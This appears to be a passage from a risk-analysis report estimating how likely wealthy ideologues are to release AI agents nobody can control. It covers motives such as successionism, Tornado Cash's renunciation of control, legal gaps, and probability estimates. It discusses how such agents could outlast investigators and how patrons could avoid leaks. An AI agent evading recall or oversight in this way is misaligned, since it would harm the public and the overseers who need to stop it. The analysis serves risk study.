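Most patrons spend money to get a particular result, and giving up control makes that result less likely. A wealthy ideologue who wants an ungoverned release has to hold a belief that makes losing control acceptable, or even the purpose of the project. One such belief is that humanity ought to end, which would leave nobody who needed to shut the agents down. Another is AI successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence. A successionist may feel that AI has not replaced humanity if it still takes orders from people. A third is that nobody should control some technologies, because anyone who can control them can also abuse them.

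Very few people want humanity to end, but many programmers think that some software should be outside anyone's control. Most of them have something harmless in mind, such as a payment system that no bank can shut down.

### Wanting humanity to end

In *Agential Risks*, Torres (2016) complained that researchers had studied dangerous technologies closely but had hardly looked at the people who might use them. As a test, Torres asked who would press a button that destroyed humanity if everyone on Earth could reach one.

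Anyone who released an uncontrolled AI agent to cause human extinction would have to want everybody else dead and accept their own death too. Most violent people don't meet both conditions. States and political militants want to change the world and go on living in it, and suicide bombers usually die so that their own side can survive. Torres found groups that wanted a world-destroying war and groups that killed themselves, such as Heaven's Gate, a sect that lost 39 members to mass suicide in 1997. No notable group had combined the two.

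The paper sorts dangerous agents into five types. Superintelligent AI and rogue states have little to do with private patrons. The other three are religious terrorists, ecoterrorists and "idiosyncratic actors", who have a private grievance. Torres's examples of the last type include Marvin Heemeyer, a Colorado welder who lost a zoning dispute. In 2004 he spent two hours knocking down buildings in his town with a bulldozer he had armoured, then shot himself; nobody else died. Torres asks what such a man would do with better technology and a grudge against civilisation, and thinks this type probably has the most potential members.

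Torres also expects that many more people could cause a catastrophe by mistake than would cause one on purpose. The risk of a mistake applies to an ungoverned release because a patron who wants an agent to do limited harm cannot correct it if it does more.

Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, start from population size. Among eight billion people, they argue, at least a handful almost certainly want to exterminate humanity. But it is much harder for one person to do this than for several working together, and a group needs a belief that its members can share. They name three:

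- A corrupt world must be destroyed so that a better one can replace it. Some religious sects and UFO cults believe this.
- Humanity must go so that other species can flourish.
- Reducing suffering is all that matters, so ending human life would be an act of kindness. Philosophers call this strong negative utilitarianism.

The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism’s Existential Threat*, the shorter version of their argument, describes such motives as "by no means common among terrorists".

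Even people who hold these beliefs often want somebody to survive. RISE, a group in Chicago in the 1970s, hoped to kill off humanity and repopulate the planet with a few enlightened revolutionaries, so it needed the planet to stay habitable. Aum Shinrikyo, the usual example of a group that wanted to end the world, also planned to survive and rule Japan. *Who shapes global risk?* (FJehn, 2026), a review of this literature, cites the sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer, who interviewed members after the Tokyo attack and concluded that they had not aimed to wipe out humanity. A patron who hopes to survive needs a weapon that will stop, and an agent that nobody can recall might not.

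The review also warns against taking apocalyptic language literally, because militant groups sometimes use it to recruit members or keep up morale. In 2023 Kallenborn and Ackerman knew of no militants who had explicitly adopted negative utilitarianism. But two years later a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, and FJehn attributes the attack to efilism, which opposes all birth on the grounds that life is suffering. The bomb was conventional and killed only the bomber.

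So the motive exists but is very rare, and the people who have it rarely have the means. FJehn describes a 2020 model by Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson in which a would-be bioterrorist must complete many steps, each harder for people with fewer resources. In the model, most of the danger comes from a small number of powerful actors, though there are far more weak ones. A rich person who wanted humanity dead would be unusually dangerous for the same reason. Money also weakens Kallenborn and Ackerman's argument about groups. A patron can hire people who do not share the belief without telling them what the work is for, and may now need very few of them.

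Kallenborn and Ackerman mention an "erratic tech billionaire" once, as an example of someone who might try to rule the world. They suggest that a would-be ruler might release a superintelligent AI, believing that it shared his ideology. He gives up the controls because he is sure that the agent will keep pursuing his goals, much as John Brown's backers trusted Brown, and not because he wants it uncontrolled. Such overconfidence may be more common than a wish for extinction.

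They conclude that the likelihood of terrorists causing extinction or the collapse of civilisation is "extremely low" in the near to medium term. In an interview that September, Ackerman called a malevolent AI built by terrorists "highly speculative" and said he would not lose sleep over the broader threat (Stone 2023, *Assessing The Risks of Existential Terrorism and AI*). Both judgements are more than three years old and concern an AI that could destroy humanity. An agent that merely keeps running and does harm would be much easier to build, but it would be of little use to someone who wants everyone dead. Ackerman thought biotechnology was the only existing technology with which terrorists could directly threaten human survival, and a patron who pursued it would want to direct the work.

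### Welcoming a successor

Some successionists expect AI to be wiser or happier than people are, and others think that intelligence matters more than the species that has it. Neither view requires hating anyone. Several influential people have said similar things, though some of their statements only forecast succession and others express approval of it.

Elon Musk wrote on X in 2025 that humanity increasingly appeared to be a "biological bootloader for digital superintelligence". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Musk had been warning of this outcome for more than ten years, so the remark isn't evidence that he wants it.

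Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award, does welcome it. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession to digital intelligence or to augmented humans was "inevitable". He argued that no single authority speaks for humanity, that researchers will discover how intelligence works and go beyond the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He encouraged people to think of AI as humanity's offspring.

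Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research and media business, organised a meeting on the subject in San Francisco in June 2025. He argues that the aim should be a "worthy successor", an AI so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future of life. He also wants governments to restrain the race to build advanced AI, because he thinks most of the systems it might produce would not be worthy.

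Critics doubt both the argument and the reasons people find it attractive. In *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, argues that such talk repeats old religious patterns, which people developed to cope with "our anxieties about life, death, and the future". The AI researcher Jan Kulveit suggested in October 2025 that successionism spreads because it comforts people who build a technology they believe could kill everyone, since they need not feel guilty if the outcome is good. Torres has also become one of the best-known critics of the idea. None of these criticisms proves successionism false, but Kulveit's would explain why it might be more popular among AI developers than among other people.

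There is no evidence that Musk, Sutton or Faggella has planned a release, and their views give them little reason to. Someone who thinks succession is inevitable has no need to risk prison to bring it about. Those who want a worthy successor should oppose the release of an ordinary agent, which might do nothing but send fraudulent emails. A successionist would have reason to favour an ungoverned release only if they also thought that the available agent was good enough, or would improve by itself, and that governments or companies would otherwise keep AI under human control permanently.

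A stranger motive is fear. Epstein describes Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment from the internet forum LessWrong, in which a future superintelligence tortures everyone who knew it might exist but did not help create it. The forum's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, banned discussion of it for some years and said it had psychologically damaged some readers. Anyone who took the idea seriously would have a reason to pay for AI development, but no particular reason to release an agent without an owner.

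### Way of the Future

Anthony Levandowski is the closest real example of a person who had the belief, the money and the skill. In 2009 he helped found Google's self-driving car programme, which paid him more than $120 million in incentives. He left in 2016 to start Otto, a self-driving lorry company that Uber soon bought for $680 million.

Anthony Levandowski filed papers in 2015, while still at Google, to set up a church called Way of the Future. Its stated purpose, quoted in Axios' *Anthony Levandowski's Church of AI has shut down* (2021), was "the realization, acceptance, and worship of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". The wording covers building the AI as well as worshipping it. *If Not a Religion, Then What?*, an academic article on the legal position of such groups, calls it the first AI-based church registered under American law.

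Levandowski told Wired in 2017 that people were going to create something that would effectively be a god, since there was no better word for a thing "a billion times smarter than the smartest human". The church was supposed to help power pass peacefully from people to machines. He also suggested that the machines might treat people as pets or as livestock, depending on how people behaved during the handover. Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, told The Revealer for *The Churches of Artificial Intelligence* that he was worried by these hints of punishment and by Levandowski appointing himself as the future god's messenger.

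The church did very little. According to The Revealer, tax records show no activities, assets, income or spending from 2015 to 2017. The church had no building or liturgy and, at the start of 2017, no website. From 2017 it held $175,172 in a bank account, about 0.15 percent of what Google had paid its founder. It apparently never spent the money, and when it closed, it gave the whole sum to the legal defence fund of the NAACP, the American civil rights organisation.

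Google sued Uber in February 2017, claiming that Levandowski had downloaded 14,000 confidential files before he left Google. He refused to testify, and Uber threatened in May to dismiss him. The next day he wrote the church's bylaws, which made him its leader until he resigned or died. Uber dismissed him two weeks later. He eventually pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had served any of the sentence. The church had dissolved at the end of 2020, according to state and federal records cited by Axios, but the public learned of it only in February 2021.

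In November 2023 Levandowski told Bloomberg that he was reviving the church and that "a couple thousand people" had joined. Epstein quotes him as speaking of worshipping "things that can see everything, be everywhere, know everything". About a year later, The Revealer looked for the congregation and found only a Reddit discussion group with 342 members, apart from legal filings and press articles. It could not establish whether Levandowski was involved in the group.

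None of these accounts reports that he built an AI for the church, hired researchers for it or tried to release anything. He has spent his career on self-driving vehicles and has run Pronto, a company in that field, since 2018. His public statements describe a peaceful transition, and nothing in the record suggests that he planned harm.

The case is some evidence that a rich and capable believer may do almost nothing to act on the belief. Levandowski put a tiny fraction of his money into the church and made sure that nobody could remove him, which is odd for someone who expects to hand over power. But he had no real opportunity to act before 2021, because no AI could yet run by itself. Capable open-weight models had begun to appear by the time he revived the church, so the years since are a better test, though a short one. It is also hard to tell how much he believed. He told the press about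 the church while he was facing a lawsuit, and Keane said that outsiders could only speculate about his sincerity.

### Technology that should have no master

The belief that some technology should have no owner is older, and people have acted on it. It goes back to the cypherpunks, a group of programmers who wanted to protect privacy with encryption. One of them, Eric Hughes, wrote in a 1993 manifesto that "software can't be destroyed" and that nobody could shut down a widely dispersed system. Bitcoin is the best-known result. Its anonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, stopped taking part around 2011, and the network has kept running.

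These programmers had practical reasons. If one company controls a payment system, it can steal from its users, raise its prices or close the accounts of people it dislikes. A government can also force the company to do these things. Removing the company's control prevents these abuses, but it also means nobody can fix a mistake or turn away a criminal.

Some people now apply similar reasoning to AI. In a16z's podcast episode *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (April 2026), Vitalik Buterin and Guillaume Verdon debated whether anyone can or should steer AI's progress, and how decentralisation would affect who benefits from it. Verdon founded the chip company Extropic and the effective accelerationism movement, whose 2022 statement of principles declared "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". But people who call for decentralised AI usually want every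 user to control a copy so that no single company controls them all, whereas an ungoverned release would leave every copy outside anyone's control. Automaton came close to that, but its creators could still inspect its agents.

### How Tornado Cash gave up its controls

Payments on Ethereum are public, so anybody who knows a person's wallet address can see what that person receives and spends. In 2019 the programmers Roman Storm, Roman Semenov and Alexey Pertsev released Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain) that hides where cryptocurrency comes from.

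A user pays a fixed amount, for example one ether, into a shared pool and keeps a secret code. Later the user withdraws the same amount to a new wallet, using a mathematical proof that shows the code belongs to one of the deposits without revealing which. If 1,000 people have each paid in one ether, an outsider who sees a withdrawal has 1,000 possible sources to consider. The developers never hold the money.

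At first the developers could still change the program, so users had to trust them not to empty the pool. The system also needed a set of random numbers to start, and anyone who knew the secrets behind them could have forged proofs and taken other people's deposits. In May 2020 the developers invited the public to help generate the numbers, and more than 1,100 people took part. The system was safe as long as at least one of them destroyed their share of the secret. The developers then gave up their power to alter the program, and after that nobody could change or stop it.

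Giving up control therefore made the product better, since users no longer had to trust its makers. Semenov told the news site CoinDesk in 2022 that the developers had designed Tornado Cash to be unstoppable and that third-party control would have defeated its purpose. The developers may also have hoped that giving up control would protect them legally. In February 2020 American prosecutors had charged the operator of Helix, a similar service for bitcoin, who, unlike them, held his customers' money.

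The developers still stood to profit. Their company, PepperSec, received about $900,000 from a venture capital fund in 2020, according to prosecutors. That December the project issued a token that gave its holders votes on matters such as fees, and set aside 30 percent of the supply for the founders and early supporters. The founders continued to run the website through which most people used the program. They gave up control of the core of the system but kept much of what made it easy to use and valuable to them.

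Tornado Cash has the execution autonomy that Truth Terminal and Automaton lacked, but only because it is small. It does the same few calculations every time, so its developers could test it thoroughly before they gave up control. Its users pay for each operation, so it needs no endowment. Nobody could predict an AI agent's behavior over several years in the same way.

### Sanctions on software

The US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list in August 2022, which made it illegal for Americans to use. The Treasury said criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through the program, including $455 million stolen by a North Korean hacking group. The $7 billion figure was misleading because it was roughly the total that had ever passed through the program, and analysts thought only a minority of that came from crime.

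The sanctions disrupted the services around the contracts but did not stop the contracts themselves. The website went down, GitHub removed the source code, and the company behind a leading stablecoin froze coins at the listed addresses. Use fell sharply, but in March 2024 the analysis company Elliptic reported that the North Korean hackers had started using the contracts again.

Six users sued, with money from Coinbase, a large American cryptocurrency exchange. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in New Orleans ruled in their favour in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The law allowed the Treasury to block foreigners' "property". The court reasoned that property is something a person can own, and that owning a thing includes being able to keep other people from using it. Nobody could keep others from using contracts that nobody could change, so the contracts were not property.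 The judges accepted that the government had a real problem with North Korean hackers, but said it was up to Congress to change the law. The Treasury took Tornado Cash off the list in March 2025.

The ruling would give an AI agent only limited help, because the authorities could still act against the owners of the machines it runs on.

### Prosecuting the people who let go

Dutch police arrested Pertsev, who lived in the Netherlands, two days after the sanctions. He argued that he could not be responsible for what strangers did with a program he no longer controlled. In May 2024 a court convicted him of laundering about $1.2 billion. The judges reasoned that Tornado Cash worked exactly as he and his colleagues had designed it to, and that if he had wanted to be able to prevent abuse, he should have built in a way to do so. They sentenced him to five years and four months in prison, and he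 appealed.

American prosecutors charged Storm and Semenov in August 2023. Semenov was abroad, and Storm went on trial in New York in July 2025. Prosecutors focused on what the founders still controlled, such as the website, and argued that the founders could have used it to screen out stolen money. On August 6 the jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. It could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to evade sanctions.

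Two weeks later Matthew Galeotti, then head of the Justice Department's criminal division, said "writing code, without ill intent, is not a crime". He also indicated that developers of truly decentralised software would not face new cases from the department like the one Storm had lost. But in March 2026, while Storm was asking the judge to overturn his conviction, prosecutors said they wanted to retry him on the two undecided charges.

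The Dutch and American courts disagree about how much giving up control matters. The American appeals court treated software that nobody controls as outside the reach of sanctions law, while the Dutch judges treated the decision to give up control as part of the offence. The New York verdict falls in between, because Storm still had a business that depended on the program. A patron who kept no website, token or income would be in a stronger position than Storm in New York, but no better off than Pertsev in the Netherlands.

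### Whether the law would stop a patron

Neither American federal law nor the European Union's AI Act appears to forbid releasing an agent simply because it has no operator. The AI Act bans certain uses of AI, such as some kinds of manipulation, and places duties on those who supply or use AI systems. Its rules for high-risk uses will require that a person can oversee and stop the system, but they might not cover an agent released for some other purpose. A California law in force since January 2026 requires developers of the largest models to publish their plans for catastrophic risks, including loss of control, but a patron who downloads a finished model is not a developer under that law.

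Ordinary criminal law covers much of the gap. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself between computers. It spread much faster than he expected and disabled thousands of machines, by some estimates a tenth of the internet at the time, and he had no way to recall it. At his trial he said he had meant no damage, but an appeals court held in 1991 that prosecutors needed to prove only that he had intended to enter the computers without permission. Although he had lost control of the program, he received three years' probation, community service and a fine of about $10,000.

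Civil law is moving the same way. Since January 2026, people sued in California over harm caused by an AI they developed, modified or used cannot argue in their defence that it acted autonomously. But a victim still has to find out who released the agent and show that it caused the harm. A patron who released an agent that had not yet harmed anyone might have committed no offence.

Punishment probably would not deter a patron who is determined to give up control of an agent. The threat can work only before the release, because afterwards the patron cannot end the harm in return for a lighter sentence. It means little to someone who expects to die, as Inshaf and Ilham Ibrahim did, or to someone who expects to remain anonymous, like Nakamoto. It might even encourage people to give up control earlier, if they think having no power over the agent will protect them. The Secret Six similarly hoped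 that not knowing Brown's plans would protect them.

Tornado Cash is limited evidence on this point. Its developers worked under their own names, and two of them lived in countries where the police could easily reach them. They do not seem to have thought they were committing crimes, and in 2020 no court had yet convicted anyone for releasing such a program. Someone who set out to release a harmful agent would know that doing so was illegal.

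The people a patron needs to hire are probably easier to deter than the patron. An engineer with a good career has a lot to lose and may not share the ideology, and the convictions of Pertsev and Storm give programmers a clear reason to ask what a well-paid secret project is for. Skilled staff would then be more expensive to hire and more likely to go to the police. This would not affect a patron who could do the work alone, as Levandowski perhaps could have.

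## How likely it is: an estimate step by step

Estimating how often rich people will release AI agents that nobody controls requires the number of rich people and a probability for each of the five conditions. Several companies count the rich and get similar figures, but nobody has measured any of the five probabilities.

### How many people could pay

The Swiss bank UBS counted 3,302 billionaires in 2026, according to Sofokleous10's *UBS* (2026). The Korea Times' *Number of billionaires surges past 3,000* (2026) reports that this was 13 percent more than the year before, the largest annual rise in five years. Forbes lists 3,428, according to City AM's *Forbes 40th Annual World's Billionaires List* (2026), and the data company Altrata finds just under 3,800, according to Fortune (2026). The totals probably differ because much of this wealth is in private companies, which are hard to value.

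A wealthy ideologue needs only millions, so the relevant group is much larger. Altrata's *World Ultra Wealth Report 2026* (2026) estimates that 556,850 people had more than $30 million in 2025. Knight Frank's *Our Wealth Sizing Model 2026 results* (2026) puts the number at 713,626 for 2026. Altrata estimates that only about 40 percent of the group's wealth is in assets they could invest. At that share, someone with $30 million would have about $12 million available to spend.

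### What 25 years without a case can show

Nobody knows of a rich person who has made an ungoverned release. Doctors face a similar problem when a surgeon reports a series of operations without a death, since the next patient could still die. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend the rule of three for such cases in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. If something has not happened in n trials, and n is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. After 300 operations without a death, the risk could still be as high as 1 in 100.

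The rule follows from the chance that an event never happens in n trials, which is (1 − p)^n if the event has probability p in each trial. That chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, and with any larger p, seeing no events would be surprising.

For billionaires, a trial can be one person living through one year. Assume an average of 2,000 billionaires over the past 25 years and 3,000 in the near future:

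2,000 × 25 = 50,000 person-years

3 / 50,000 = 0.00006 per person-year

0.00006 × 3,000 = 0.18 releases a year

The average of 2,000 billionaires may be too high. UBS (2024) reported that their number rose from 1,757 to 2,682 in the previous ten years, and there were fewer before that. With an average of 1,500, the limit would be 0.24 a year.

Even a rate of 0.18 a year means one release every five or six years on average, and an 83 percent chance of at least one in the next ten. The absence of releases so far therefore rules out very little.

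Only a longer period would lower the limit, because the size of the group cancels out. For a group of constant size N over T years, the limit for the whole group is N × 3/(N × T), or 3/T. Half a million people with more than $30 million therefore give the same limit as 3,000 billionaires over the same period.

Most of the 25 years should not count, because no capable agent existed for most of that time. If we assume that only the last two years count, the limit is 3/2, or 1.5 releases a year. Some releases may also have gone unnoticed. For example, an agent that broke down within a day might leave no public trace. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly anyone looked before accepting a report of no harm. If we also assume that only one release in four came to light, the limit rises to six a year.

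The true rate could also be far below these limits. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new dye for X-ray images that had caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives a limit of 1.8 percent, although the old dye's known risk was only 0.15 percent. They started from the old dye's risk, added the data from the 167 patients, and estimated the new dye's risk at 0.022 percent, about 80 times lower than the limit.

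Ungoverned releases have no old dye to compare with, and the choice of starting point then largely determines the answer. Winkler and his co-authors describe a starting belief as if it were an earlier record of a events in a + b trials. After n further trials without an event, the estimate is:

a / (a + b + n)

Statisticians often set a and b both to 1, or both to 0.5, when they want to assume as little as possible. For 3,000 billionaires over two years, n is 6,000, and these choices give about 0.5 and 0.25 releases a year, respectively. Setting a and b to 0.01 gives 0.005. The highest estimate is 100 times the lowest, although all three use the same evidence.

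### Why the least cautious person decides

Even if nearly all rich people would refuse to release such an agent, it takes only one to do it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyse situations in which each of several people can do something that affects everyone, without needing the others' agreement. In their model all of them want the best for everybody, but each misjudges the value of the act by a random amount. If the act is harmful, most of them will probably see that it is. The person with the most favourable estimate may still think it is worth doing, and that person's estimate decides what happens. The chance that at least one of N people goes ahead is:

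1 − (1 − p)^N

Here p is the chance that any one person goes ahead and N is the number of people, so (1 − p)^N is the chance that all of them hold back. In one of the paper's examples, p is about 16 percent, and with only four people the chance that at least one goes ahead is around 50 percent.

The formula also works for people who act out of ideology rather than by mistake. The values of p in this table are assumptions.

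| Chance that any one person acts | At least one of 3,302 billionaires | At least one of 556,850 people with over $30 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 28% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3% | 99.6% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.3% | 43% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.03% | 5% |

N should include only people who could do it. For Greenfinger, the imaginary billionaire who cools the planet, N may be zero, because he would need a government's consent. The formula also assumes that people decide independently. But rich people share advisers and read the same news, so the same argument may deter them all or persuade them all.

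People can also correct for the unilateralist's curse. Someone who realises that many others could have acted but none has should suspect that their estimate of the action's value is too high. Bostrom and his colleagues calculate how favourable an estimate should be before a person acts on it, and that threshold rises quickly with the number of people who could act. A wealthy ideologue who thinks everybody else is corrupt or deluded is unlikely to make this correction.

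One of the paper's historical examples resembles an ungoverned release quite closely, even though the man responsible had no extreme ideology. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England and set them free. Many other people could have done the same, but Australia had almost no wild rabbits at the time. Austin reportedly said that a few "could do little harm" and would provide some hunting. The rabbits fed themselves, multiplied and could not be recalled, and they destroyed large areas of farmland.

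Bostrom and his colleagues admit that history does not clearly support a rule against acting alone, because much of what people now regard as progress began with someone most contemporaries opposed. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. An online reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, takes up this concession. This dispute over whether people should hold back does not change the chance that one of them will go ahead.

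### How long a paid team can keep a secret

A patron who hires people has to worry that one of them will talk. Suppose there are 20 staff and each has a 5 percent chance of talking in any year. Both numbers are assumptions. The chance that at least one talks within a year is:

1 − 0.95^20 = 64 percent

Over two years, the chance of exposure is 87 percent. With five staff it is 23 percent in the first year, and with one it is 5 percent. AI systems that replace hired programmers would therefore make a project much easier to hide.

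The 5 percent may be much too high. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated leak rates from three American scandals that insiders exposed: mass surveillance by the National Security Agency, the Tuskegee study that left men with syphilis untreated, and faulty forensic work at the FBI. His rates range from about 4 to 245 in a million per person per year. At the highest rate, a team of 20 would have only a 0.5 percent chance of a leak in a year.

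Grimes deliberately made his rates low. For the surveillance case he divided by all 30,000 of the agency's employees, though far fewer could have known about the programme. For the FBI case he used 500 forensic staff, but only 28 people did the hair analysis at the centre of the scandal. Using 28 in his formula gives a leak rate of about 0.4 percent per person per year, or about 8 percent per year for a team of 20. His cases also involved government employees with secure jobs. A patron's staff might be more loyal if they shared the ideology, or less loyal if they discovered that the work was criminal. Grimes concludes that when conspiracies stay secret, it is probably because few people are involved.

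A leak does not always stop a project either, as John Brown's raid and the Easter bombings in Sri Lanka showed.

Some projects don't need secrecy. If a release is lawful or looks harmless, the patron can hire openly, and an employee who talks to a journalist publicizes the project. Sigil Wen announced Automaton and gave interviews about it, and Austin had no reason to hide that he was releasing rabbits. No clear law forbids releasing an agent that has no operator, so a patron who believed the agent would do good might see nothing to conceal. The 64 percent applies only to projects that would alarm the police or the staff. For the others, the main obstacle would be that the public knew who had released the agent and could start looking for faults in it immediately.

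### Multiplying the five conditions

The estimate below starts from Altrata's figure of 556,850 people. Every probability in the table is an assumption, and each applies only if the conditions above it have come true.

| Condition | Assumed low value | Assumed high value | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds a belief that favours such a release | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| Starts to pay for one in a given year | 1% | 10% | 10 |
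| Obtains the skill to build the agent | 10% | 60% | 6 |
| Gives up control | 5% | 50% | 10 |
| The agent survives for six months | 1% | 30% | 30 |
| **Expected releases a year, all five together** | **0.0000003** | **0.5** | **1.8 million** |

The low values give one successful release in about 3.6 million years, and the high values give one every two years.

The cases give some reasons for these ranges but do not narrow them much. The high value for belief means about 56 people worldwide, and the low value means probably nobody. Anthony Levandowski's barely funded church suggests that believers may spend little. Aum Shinrikyo's factory supports a low value for skill, while the short lag of open-weight models supports a high one. The historical patrons are weak evidence about giving up control, because few of them had a way to do it. For survival, the unproven record of Automaton's agents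 favours a low value, and a large endowment favours a higher one.

Two years without a case don't rule out even the high result of 0.5 releases a year. At that rate, the chance of seeing none in two years would be 37 percent. By the rule of three, ruling out that rate would take six years without a case.

**Belief affects the estimate most.** Replacing its low value with its high one multiplies the estimate by 100. If we knew how many rich people hold such a belief, the highest result would be 18,000 times the lowest, rather than 1.8 million times. Which factor matters most depends on the assumed ranges, but the range for belief should be wide because no survey asks the rich about ungoverned releases, and those who favoured one might not answer honestly.

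The agent's chance of survival is the second-largest source of doubt about the present risk, after the number of people with an extreme belief, but it could change faster. One new generation of models might raise it from 1 percent to 30 percent, while the number of believers would probably take longer to grow. A sudden rise in the risk would therefore more likely come from better agents.

The choice of whom to count affects the results even more than belief does. Counting 3,302 billionaires instead of 556,850 people divides every result by about 170, which lowers the high estimate to 0.003 a year.

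The two totals are also more extreme than the values that produce them. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several upper limits compounds their pessimism. If each of the five high values independently had a 5 percent chance of being too low, the chance that all of them were too low would be about 3 in 10 million. Combining the low values compounds their optimism in the same way.

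Cautious numbers can also mislead when used in a further calculation, as Winkler and his co-authors show with a real case. A newborn girl tested positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 other babies had correctly tested negative. The rule of three gave a cautious upper limit for the rate of false alarms. Using that limit put her chance of having the disorder at 1.8 percent, compared with 5.3 percent using their best estimate of the rate, so the cautious figure made a serious illness look less likely. Winkler and his co-authors recommend working with the whole range of possible values instead.

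One way to get an estimate from the table is to assume that each condition is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range, on a scale where every tenfold step has the same length. The average result is about 0.002 releases a year, or roughly a 2 percent chance of a release in ten years. The midpoint on the same scale is about six times lower, at one in 2,700 a year. The average is higher because a few combinations of high values contribute most of it. Neither number is a forecast, since different assumed ranges would give different answers.

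The conditions are also linked. If everyone who held the belief and built the agent went on to give up control, the low result would be 20 times higher. A team skilled enough to build the agent would be more likely to build one that lasts. But an extreme belief can make that skill harder to obtain, as happened with Aum.

### What falling costs do to the value of wealth

AI has made software work much cheaper, as Nicholas Carlini's compiler showed. If the cost of building an agent also falls, a patron can hire fewer people, which reduces the risk of a leak, and can afford to try again after a failure. That raises the chances of obtaining the skill and of producing an agent that survives. Lower costs may also bring in patrons who would risk $100,000 but not $10 million.

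The same fall in costs makes wealth less of an advantage. The table, based on Altrata's counts for 2025, shows how many people could afford a project if they were willing to spend a tenth of what they own, and how many of them have more than $30 million.

| Cost of the project | Wealth needed | People who could pay | Share with more than $30 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $100 million | 117,000 | 100% |
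| $3 million | $30 million | 557,000 | 100% |
| $500,000 | $5 million | 5.9 million | 10% |
| $100,000 | $1 million | 50.9 million | 1% |

If a release cost $3 million, only a very rich person could pay for it. If it cost $100,000 and the belief were equally common at every level of wealth, about 99 of every 100 people who held the belief and could afford a release would have less than $30 million. An ordinary programmer with savings might be more likely to carry one out than any of these patrons, because a programmer would not have to hire anyone. Falling costs could therefore raise the total risk while making the rich a smaller part of it. Growth in the number of rich people matters much less. Altrata expects 746,570 people to have more than $30 million by 2030, which would raise the estimate by about a third.

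How much advantage the rich keep depends on what an agent needs to survive. If it needs only one clever design, money hardly matters once the design exists, because a copy costs almost nothing. If new copies must keep replacing those that investigators take down, somebody has to pay for new machines every month. Cheaper AI would help the investigators too, so keeping up with them might not become any cheaper. A patron with $10 million could then keep an agent going long after a programmer's savings had run out.
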